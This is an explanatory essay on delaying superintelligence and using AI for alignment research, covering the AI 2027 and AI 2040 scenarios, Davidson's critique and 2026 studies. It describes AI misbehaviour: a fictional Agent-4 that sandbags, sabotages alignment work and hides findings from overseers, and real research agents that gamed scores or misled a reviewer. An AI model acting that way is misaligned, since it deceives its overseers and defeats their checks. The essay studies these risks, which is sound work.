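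Delay has a downside even under a perfect agreement. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that causes other than AI carry a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe. If safe superintelligence would end both, he estimates that another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misalignment by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. He thinks research could easily achieve that reduction each year for at least a few years.

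Bostrom's model of the best delay uses a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The 2.5% comes from assuming that people have 40 years left on average and face the same risk every year, although most of their risk comes later in life. Carlsmith's lower rate is probably more accurate for a delay of a few years.

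Carlsmith worries most that restraint would concentrate power. Countries might merge their AI development into one project, or one country might use AI to gain military dominance and then impose a pause on everyone else. Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states that ignored the rules or used a pause to catch up. He thinks these dangers could make a particular slowdown a mistake even if a serious risk of misalignment remained, and he wants advocates of a slowdown to say so.

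### Criticisms of the framework

John Wentworth, who had argued in 2022 that AI could easily fool people with bad proposals, thought Carlsmith had sorted the worries people express about AI more than the ways future AI might actually fail. Wentworth considered a single scale of capability an oversimplification, but a reasonable one in a toy model. He was more doubtful about the safety range, because it could mean the most capable AI that a company could use safely if it did everything right, or if it coordinated as well as real companies do, and the difference could be very large.

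Wentworth also asked whose safety range and whose frontier the model described, since humanity's survival depends on every developer. Carlsmith granted that he might be too attached to the existing debate, but said he had discussed multiple developers in an earlier essay and preferred a simple model. The problem still matters for a late slowdown, because AI in the sweet spot at a company with excellent security may be in the spicy zone once a careless rival steals it.

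A single scale of AI capability can also mislead. In an interview 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy before joining the AI evaluator METR, said that AI might become brilliant at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, including safety research. Developers could then have six months' warning of superintelligence but no AI able to help them prepare. Cotra thought this was less likely because much safety research resembles other machine learning work, but she expected AI to be weaker at moral philosophy, negotiation and policy.

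In a separate discussion of automated alignment, one participant denied that safety research had a feedback loop comparable to the one for capabilities. The participant expected each advance in AI to leave safety research further behind, and thought a halt was by far the most plausible way to give safety research an advantage.

Another participant replied with a calculation. Suppose a company has AI that produces three million years of expert labour a year and thinks 50 times as fast as people, and that 20% of it works on alignment. In two months it would do roughly as much as 10,000 top experts could do in eight years. The critic objected that the calculation assumed the AI researchers were trustworthy, which was the point in dispute. The calculation is a good reason to think AI labour could be plentiful but no evidence that it would be honest, and the participant who made it had put the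 chance that such systems would scheme by default at about 40%.

A reader of *AI for AI safety* noticed that almost all of Carlsmith's present-day examples of AI helping alignment involved catching or blocking bad behaviour. Carlsmith expects such methods to be insufficient for superintelligence, and thinks developers will eventually need some control over AI systems' motivations. So AI labour could make current systems much safer without helping to make more capable ones safe.

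One critic objected more broadly that companies were admitting alignment was too hard for them, then relying on an untried method to solve it. The critic compared this to planning a moon landing with wooden rockets and assuming someone would invent a better material. Companies with such a plan, the critic argued, should at least say that it is frighteningly risky and that they would prefer to coordinate and slow down.

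This is a strong objection to automating alignment at full speed. It is weaker against a late slowdown, because developers who have stopped can choose not to resume if the research fails. But they would still have to build AI close to the dangerous level before they knew whether the method worked. Carlsmith shares part of the concern, since he thinks companies could use talk of AI for safety as an excuse to develop dangerous systems.

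### Whether companies would use the labour for safety

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to give AI a growing role in making later AI safe. She thought the basic idea was sound, but only if there was a period of at least six months to a year in which AI was very useful and not yet uncontrollable. If AI went from broadly capable to superintelligent in days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice in time.

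Cotra thought the most likely reason for failure was that companies wouldn't move enough AI labour to safety. A company with AI equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign the equivalent of only 100 to safety. That could be more than its whole human safety team, but it would be 0.1% of the labour, and the rest could be making AI more capable. Wiblin, her interviewer, noted that no company had said what share of its AI labour it would redirect. OpenAI had named a figure for computing power in 2023, but its Superalignment team reportedly never received anything close to it.

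On this view, a slowdown is partly a decision about what AI works on. Cotra imagined a range from nearly all AI labour going into further AI progress to none of it. A company that moved half its AI researchers from capabilities to safety would be slowing down and automating alignment at once. Cotra hoped that developers would also pause at the brink of an intelligence explosion, and wanted a change that might otherwise take one year to be spread over 10 or 20. Small steps seemed better to Cotra than a ten-year pause followed by a sudden jump.

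A law requiring companies to spend half their computing power on safety would be hard to enforce, because regulators would have to decide what counted as safety research. If the companies agreed among themselves to do the same, they might break competition law. Cotra wanted companies to report how much of their human and AI labour went to safety, and to raise that share steadily as AI improved. A large company would find a gradual increase easier than suddenly redirecting most of its AI in the middle of a race.

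## April 2025 to July 2026: Slowdowns in the scenarios AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has written two long scenarios, AI 2027 and AI 2040, that work out who would make each decision in a late slowdown and how long each step would take. This detail makes plans for such a slowdown easier to judge. In AI 2027, a company slows development for a few months after a scandal. In AI 2040, the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years.

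Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the first scenario, *AI 2027*, as a forecast with two endings. They wrote the "race" ending first, asking at each stage what would happen next. Then they returned to a decision late in the story and wrote a "slowdown" ending, because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people role-played such events. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

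### A vote to slow down

By the autumn of 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain depends on an AI system called Agent-4, which makes the company's research on algorithms 70 times as fast as it would be without AI. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

Agent-4 also does alignment research, and it sabotages the part that might expose it. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its workings. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests Agent-4 has been devoting some of its ability to holding back. Tools that monitor its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But these tools sometimes raise false alarms, so nobody has proof.

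The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and have Agent-3 help design a system that is less capable but easier to understand. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate, because stopping alone could give China the lead. In October someone leaks the team's memo to The New York Times. After a public outcry, the government sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee OpenBrain, and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

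The committee acts because it has evidence that the AI is working against the company, and because the public knows about it. Advocates of a late slowdown propose a different trigger, which is AI reaching expert level. Nobody at OpenBrain planned to stop at that point, and by the time of the vote Agent-4 is better than the best people in most fields. That is probably well past Carlsmith's sweet spot, since Agent-4 also runs the company's computer security.

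### What the "Safer" models do

OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Researchers then question saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, without letting them communicate, and get contradictory answers. They work out that Agent-4 has mostly solved how to understand a neural network's internal workings. It hid the solution so that it could align the next system to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down.

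The company brings in several dozen outside experts and restarts its older models. It puts the most resources into keeping an AI's reasoning readable, so it makes its next model, Safer-1, think in written English. It avoids training Safer-1 to make those thoughts look good, since that could teach it to hide what it is thinking. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because the rest of its training is much the same as Agent-4's, but people can see its plans and how its goals differ from the intended ones.

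This makes alignment a much more experimental problem. Researchers try a training method, read the resulting model's reasoning, compare its goals with the intended ones, and try another method. AI does most of the intellectual work and all of the coding, while people read the reports and safety cases and argue about them. According to *AI 2027*, hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without AI.

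| Model | Date in the story | Speed-up of AI research | Can people follow its reasoning? | Is it aligned? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-4 | Until October 2027 | 70 times | No | No |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 times | Yes | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | More capable than Safer-1 | Yes | Yes |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 times | Not directly, but Safer-2 can | Researchers accept the safety case |
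| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Superintelligent | No | Researchers disagree |

The delay is short, because OpenBrain has a system well beyond Agent-4 by February and so works with a weaker one for about four months at most. Superintelligence arrives six months after the vote. Even with Safer-1, OpenBrain makes 20 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress each month, so it slows down only relative to its earlier pace.

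OpenBrain still loses its lead because of the delay, and DeepCent catches up by December. OpenBrain stays in the race because the President has forced five other American AI companies to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. Diplomats discuss a verified slowdown with China, but the two governments don't trust each other enough to agree on anything. They sign a treaty only in the summer of 2028, after superintelligent AI systems negotiate it for them.

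In AI 2027, people can no longer check the research as of April 2028. AI produces most of the safety case for Safer-4 and most of the tests behind it. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind, so the date of the hand-off depends more on a rival than on the state of alignment research.

### How much depends on luck

Kokotajlo and colleagues described this ending as their best guess at how people might get through by "a combination of luck, rude awakenings, pivots, intense technical alignment effort" and good people winning power struggles. They did not recommend it as a course of action. They thought slowing down was better than racing, but they disagreed with many of the ending's other choices and considered its technical assumptions optimistic.

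The story depends on a lot of luck. Someone leaks the memo, and the vote would have gone the other way if two members had changed their minds. The copies of Agent-4 fail to agree on a lie, and what they were hiding is simple enough for people to understand. The new models' written reasoning stays honest, and researchers find a training method that works within a few months. If five such events were independent and each had a 70% chance, the chance of all five happening would be only about 17%. These figures are invented, but they show how a plan that needs several plausible events can still be unlikely to succeed.

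The authors added that many people, notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seemed to be aiming for something like this ending, and invited them to write their own version. Neither company had publicly adopted such a plan, but both hoped AI would help solve alignment in time.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours several reasons to doubt that a few months would be enough. A capable, misaligned AI could hide its failures until it no longer needed to, so researchers couldn't rely on tests to find and fix them. Developers might change their basic methods several times on the way to superintelligence and have to redo some training runs each time. Safe methods might also take longer or need more computing power. He expected alignment to take more than a year, and thought even a decade would probably be too short if humans did the research without AI help.

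He thought AI could change this. He found it plausible that a billion honest, human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve alignment in a few years, though someone would first have to make them honest.

How long a developer can delay depends on who is willing to take part, as Greenblatt's 2025 estimates showed. OpenBrain's two-month lead in *AI 2027* is at the bottom of the range he gave for a company acting alone. *AI 2040* assumes something close to his most favourable case, a strong international agreement that provides about ten years. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt as one of that scenario's six authors, so the similar figures do not independently support each other.

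### The agreement in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario begins with AI on course for superintelligence in 2030.

Scott Alexander wrote some of the scenario, but gives his own opinions in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten. He explains that the scenario's main assumption is that the US government makes only good choices, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat if it benefits them. As an intelligence explosion approaches in the late 2020s, a US president proposes that the US and China regulate AI jointly. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

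The agreement works even if neither side trusts the other. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can control where new ones go. They find existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The scenario estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Each country moves these chips into data centres that the other can inspect, and monitoring equipment shows what the chips are doing. Alexander writes that this equipment would take one to two years to develop.

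In the scenario, companies have to publish their AI research, including how they train their models, but customers' conversations remain private. This lets outside researchers and rival companies look for dangers, and makes it harder for a company to give its AI hidden loyalties. It also helps other companies and countries catch up, which is meant to reduce the risk that a few people use AI to seize power.

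Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the basic proposal as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe. Under the deal, existing companies keep training and selling models, but only up to a shared capability ceiling, which the two countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Improvements come mostly from more computing power, while regulators decide which new algorithms are too dangerous to use.

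In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the ceiling, when AI has reached about the level of the best human experts. This is a late slowdown on a very large scale. Billions of AI systems then work on alignment, and the plan proceeds in stages:

1. People keep the AI systems in secure data centres and monitor their work, so that safety doesn't depend on the systems' good intentions.
2. Researchers use what the systems produce to make expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative, even if they can't yet guarantee its behaviour in every situation.
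3. They put far more of these trustworthy systems to work on alignment, for what Alexander calls tens of billions of researcher-years.
4. The systems develop a kind of AI that people can understand much better, or whose safety they can prove mathematically.

By the scenario's dates, this work takes about five years, although Alexander writes of spending roughly ten. Once people are very certain that the AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give it control over the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Human governments continue to decide ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows, but Alexander says this is mainly to keep the story moving. He thinks people should wait if the aligned AI says it needs until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence would be safe.

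| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a leak to the press | A coming intelligence explosion leads to the deal; expert-level AI leads to the main pause |
| Length | About four months below Agent-4's level; superintelligence after six | Superintelligence ten years later than it would otherwise have arrived, or more if alignment is unsolved |
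| Who decides | A committee of one company's executives and US officials | The US and Chinese governments |
| What AI does meanwhile | Helps find a training method, then designs its successors | Does most alignment research, and much of the world's other work |

According to 80,000 Hours, the economy still roughly doubles each year during the delay, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments share out the proceeds, so most people are rich by today's standards. This growth helps answer the objection that a pause would sacrifice the benefits of AI. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. But the growth also means the countries must keep a dangerous technology at a fixed level while their economies come to depend on it.

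### The odds, and the case against waiting longer

The authors gave Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of adoption. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it were adopted. Together, these imply a roughly 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo expected that people would not solve alignment in time and thought that, under the conditions of 2026, AI would more likely than not turn against them.

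A 15% risk of catastrophe might be a good reason to wait much longer, and AI 2040 treats an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S, as a serious proposal that might even turn out to be better. Its main objection is that a halt probably wouldn't last. Alexander compares it with START and New START, the US–Russian treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before the second expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt ended without progress on alignment, the race would resume with the main problem unsolved.

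The missing 1.5% of chips are another reason. Alexander assumes that a government has hidden them all and is using them to build AI in secret. The authors calculate that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. In a list of further research questions, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates that a tenfold cut in the computing power used for research makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower. On that basis, if an explosion took an open project one year, it would take a secret project with 1.5% of the computing power about 26 years, or between 10 and 44 years across the range the authors consider likely.

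Over a few decades, better chips and algorithms would also reduce the resources needed to build a dangerous AI. If a university laboratory could build one, inspectors could no longer rely on finding large data centres. Alexander adds that delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that aligned AI might prevent.

These arguments support a limit of a few decades more than they support 2040 in particular. They also conflict with the plan's provision that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Aligned AI would make a long wait safer by guarding against war and cheating, but it wouldn't exist if the research had failed. The countries would then have to maintain the agreement by themselves, and AI 2040 expresses doubt that they could.

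### Davidson's objection

The most detailed criticism came from Tom Davidson, whom the authors had asked for comments on a draft. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city, then using dry tinder to build structures for studying and guiding the fire. The tinder is computing power, which would build up as in the hardware overhang Belrose described. The agreement holds back software from about 2030 but lets data centre construction continue, so if it breaks down, an intelligence explosion would be much faster than if nobody had delayed it.

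He bases his estimate on the authors' own figures. From 2030 to 2033, the world's stock of computing power grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Three years of this gives 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold growth. One more year at 0.7 and six at about 0.2 give another 1.9, which is roughly 100-fold again. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, the speed-up is:

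- by 2033, 5 × 5 = 25 times
- by 2040, 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times, which Davidson rounds to 600

An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These times depend heavily on the factor of five. The AI Futures Project's own estimate of the factor is six, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 3.5 and 8.

| Speed-up from ten times the computing power | A one-year explosion if the deal fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 |
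| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2 to 3 days |
| 5 times (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times (AI Futures Project) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are hard to take literally. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that more chips won't produce the result of a week-long experiment on the first day. But the work's objection doesn't depend on an explosion that lasts only hours. Kokotajlo suggested that the remaining time might shrink from a year to about a month by 2033, which would already leave people little chance to correct mistakes.

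Davidson says that software creates tinder too. Companies publish new algorithms that regulators then forbid them to use, so a country that broke the agreement could put years of banned ideas into practice almost at once. More companies and countries would also have enough computing power to try, and each would have a reason to go first because it feared that another might.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. If an ordinary intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster would add little risk. But Davidson also considers a world where a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%. In that world, a failed Plan A could cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

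#### Whether countries would enforce the agreement

The scenario already includes a remedy for this problem, which is to let each country destroy the data centres that its rival builds after the agreement begins. The United States might build its new ones in Mongolia and China might build in Canada, so that an attack on them would be less likely to start a major war. The chips would also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. If the agreement failed, computing power would return to about its original level.

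Davidson doubts that either country could detect a violation and respond within days, but he worries more that it would choose not to respond. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Here the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because its rival would destroy its data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, the punishing country might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

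China would have a further reason to hesitate before punishing an American violation. Under the plan, China has 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35%. If punishment left both countries with only the older chips they had put in storage, China would have 8% and the United States 80%, so China's share would fall from more than half of the American share to a tenth of it.

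Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the consequences of destroying data centres should be enormous, so that countries would do it only to stop something they feared even more, and not over a trade dispute. He thought that if one country rushed ahead and the others weren't frightened enough to respond, the danger would probably still be lower than without an agreement, because everyone would have had years to study the research and criticise the safety case.

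This reply depends on governments judging the danger correctly. A new president might be too optimistic, or a government with only a few days to decide might take too long. Kokotajlo acknowledged that his greatest worry about the plan was that regulators would approve something dangerous. He thought anyone very afraid of this should prefer a complete halt.

#### Slowing hardware instead of software

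Davidson suggests the reverse, which is to stop building data centres and chip factories but let software improve slowly. If the agreement then failed, countries would have little extra computing power and would need time to build more.

He accepts that this has disadvantages. With less computing power, developers would have to turn sooner from large models that reason in readable English to more efficient systems whose reasoning people can't read. Software also leaks more easily to secret projects. But he thinks software is the better place to start, because countries could add hardware later if software proved too dangerous, but would find it much harder to destroy valuable data centres they had already built.

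Kokotajlo called this a very reasonable alternative and said he would be very happy with it. He preferred the published version partly because people can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspected that new kinds of AI cause more misalignment than larger versions of existing ones. He added that if a safe method needed ten times as much computing power, a world that was building more could supply it within a year or two.

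Both arguments are about keeping options open. Kokotajlo is right that an algorithm is harder to remove than a building, but Davidson is probably right that governments would be very reluctant to destroy the buildings. The choice also affects how much alignment research gets done during a pause, because the chips that would speed up an intelligence explosion also run the AIs doing alignment research. If hardware stops growing, a failed agreement is less dangerous, but fewer AIs can do research while it lasts.

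There is also a trade-off between the risks from small and large violations. The more AI progress depends on computing power, the less dangerous a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would be, but the faster an intelligence explosion would be if a country took over the big data centres. If progress depends only weakly on computing power, Davidson's objection is weaker, but secret projects are a bigger problem.

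Davidson also worries that the plan would let China nearly catch up with the United States, making China more likely to win if the race resumed. He fears this could lead to a single global dictator. But he considers neither objection decisive, and thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

### Critics who want a longer halt

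Some critics think the plan still allows too much AI research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that monitoring data centres would then be useless. The commenter disliked the plan's requirement that companies publish their research, and wanted to restrict the spread of new ideas, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear weapons.

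Another participant asked how this would keep an agreement stable. If American and Chinese officials both knew about such an algorithm and the public didn't, either government could use it in secret. The commenter replied that the aim was to gain time, and estimated a 95% chance of human extinction within three years even if only the two governments had the algorithm. One of the scenario's authors objected that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, but was open to stronger limits if they had enough political support.

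The disagreement is partly about who can do useful alignment research. The commenter put more trust in a few theorists who need hardly any computing power, and so would welcome a cut in the world's supply. The plan relies on vast numbers of AI systems to do the research, and they need a great deal of computing power. Anyone who doubts that those systems could do the work will also doubt the main reason for developing AI to expert level before stopping.

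A staff member at Lightcone, which had worked on *AI 2040* for months, preferred either a halt of more than 25 years or a version that restricts the supply of chips, as Davidson's does. They thought such restrictions alone might provide 15 to 30 years in many cases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances until AI development can continue without catastrophic risks, while people keep using today's safe applications. The agreement would stop development before AI could do the research that Plan A relies on it to do.

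Another critic wanted to use a long halt to increase human intelligence, and suggested that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. One of the authors replied that more intelligent people might simply build superintelligence faster. They also thought it almost impossible to raise the whole population's intelligence in less than about 30 years, and very unlikely even within 60, partly because public attitudes would have to change first. So the critic's proposal needs an agreement that lasts for decades, whereas Plan A needs AI systems that people can trust within about ten years.

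Kokotajlo also came to accept the criticism that the scenario treats a deal with China as a condition for regulating AI at all. By late July he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and seek a deal if China raced ahead. He tentatively suggested requiring AI companies to limit research and training to 20% of their computing power, down from what he guessed was about half, and use the rest to serve customers. He thought this might slow progress by 25–50% and would be fairly easy to check. It would probably also slow China, since Chinese developers copy many American ideas. Such a rule could begin long before AI reached expert level, but unless regulators treated alignment separately, it would also limit computing power for alignment research.

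## August to December 2026: AI does some alignment research, and companies propose limits

Under the plan, developers stop when AI can do alignment research about as well as human experts. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two studies that help show how close AI was to that level. In one, AI agents found better fixes for known alignment failures than experienced researchers had proposed. In the other, the best model was clearly worse than experienced researchers at judging which safety projects were promising.

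### Fixing ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to fix ten alignment failures in small open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Public benchmarks already measured all ten failures, which included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and concealing uncertainty.

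The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one failure at a time:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five others each chose a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read their code and blocked forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. Each agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.
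5. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap. The agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, rather than the 33% an ordinary average would give. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

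For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the failures. After searching for an average of 6.4 hours, the agents had a method that beat the best human idea on each of the seven. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

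The comparison favours the agents because they could look at a score, change the method and try again, while the people never learned how their ideas had done. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues treated the result mainly as support for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the best ones. Agents are cheaper for the search, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid the researchers.

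More surprisingly, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents had all read a survey of human research, and they mostly followed it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same approach, which built on a 2023 paper. The agents could evidently find a good starting point in a field that people had already surveyed.

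Another test came close to the plan's central step, in which one generation of AI helps to align the next. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already had some training related to alignment, the score covered only the same ten failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

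Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, none of which became a winning method. Usually an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by luck, but in eight cases it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate offers little reassurance about AI that schemes.

### What a clear target leaves untested

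People did some of the hardest work before the agents started. They noticed ten kinds of bad behaviour, decided that these mattered and built tests for them. A failure that first appears in a more capable model has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

Slow feedback is also a problem. An agent that needs half an hour for each training run can do at most 96 runs in 48 hours. If a failure shows up only after a model has worked on a task for two days, the agent can test only one fix in the same 48 hours. Chen and colleagues warned that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

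In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) considered a plan in which agents build the safety case for each new generation and take over the research once they outperform people at every relevant task. They argued that this could convince researchers that a badly misaligned AI was safe, even if no agent was sabotaging the work. People can miss the agents' mistakes on tasks that are hard to supervise, and those mistakes can end up in the safety case.

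*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes smaller versions of this problem in three sets of experiments at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, full of jargon. Finnveden had worried that human supervisors would be too few and too slow, but in these runs researchers often came away with wrong or biased impressions even when they read the changes. Models also raised the score in ways that missed the purpose of the task.

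### Judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could recognise a good safety project from its proposal. Experienced researchers scored proposals for experiments, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The study kept only the judgements that the researchers were strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Models then had to say which proposal in each pair the researchers had preferred.

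The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done hardly better than guessing. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between its score and the estimate for a researcher.

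Small differences in judgement add up when someone chooses among many ideas, as in Leike's suggestion of taking the best of a million. Suppose a laboratory picks one of eight proposals in a knockout contest, so the best proposal has to win three comparisons. A judge who is right 77% of the time will pick it about 46% of the time, compared with about 22% for a judge who is right 60% of the time and 12.5% for one who guesses. These figures assume that the experts are correct and that the judge's errors are independent, and both assumptions are generous.

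*TASTE* may also understate what models can do. A reader on LessWrong calculated that the human judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The reader added that Fable 5 had done very little reasoning and couldn't search the web, so neither side had given a considered opinion. And the test measures agreement with experts, who might be wrong about which projects would succeed.

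Models also did badly on *TastyBench*, an earlier test that used a different standard. It asked them to predict which of two papers would gain citations faster. The researchers suspected, however, that citations were a flawed measure of good taste. Both tests are weak, but they are the only direct measurements here of the ability that Leike's plan depended on most.

### Why nobody can date the trigger

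In 2023 Leike had divided alignment research into ordinary machine learning work and the harder job of deciding what to study. By late 2026 AI was good at much of the machine learning work but had shown little ability to decide what to study. Whether it had reached the level of a human expert depended on which kind of work someone meant.

By August, AI could probably do alignment research, if that means fixing a problem that already has a reliable score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, who was by then at Anthropic, had already concluded in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research was practical. They based this on the weak-supervision experiment described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The *TASTE* results suggest that AI couldn't yet do alignment research if that also includes choosing the problems.

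Developers can't safely avoid the question by waiting until AI meets both standards, because the dangerous acceleration might come first. An AI system with poor research judgement can still make rapid progress on capabilities, since it can quickly find out by experiment which of its ideas work. It could therefore speed up capabilities research a great deal before it could run an alignment project alone.

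METR's findings from that November support this concern. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely software tasks, and their length is the time a skilled person would need. That length had been about an hour in March 2025, and by November public models managed up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

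At that rate, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year. If researchers spent seven months arguing about whether AI had reached expert level at alignment, that length would nearly quadruple. METR also found progress on tasks that are hard to score, so models' judgement may have improved since the *TASTE* test in August.

Outsiders would have trouble checking a company's answer. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about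 how to combine it.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that seems much simpler, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to help set shared safety limits.

Suppose a sentence continues with three particular words, and a model had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For a text of n words or word fragments, the formula is:

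perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Pachocki argued that most of the later methods for building AI products only harness the intelligence that comes from this simple process. If so, perplexity measures the source of a model's abilities more directly than a collection of tests does.

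He wanted developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He also published OpenAI's own figures, even though doing so would give rivals a clearer view of the company's progress.

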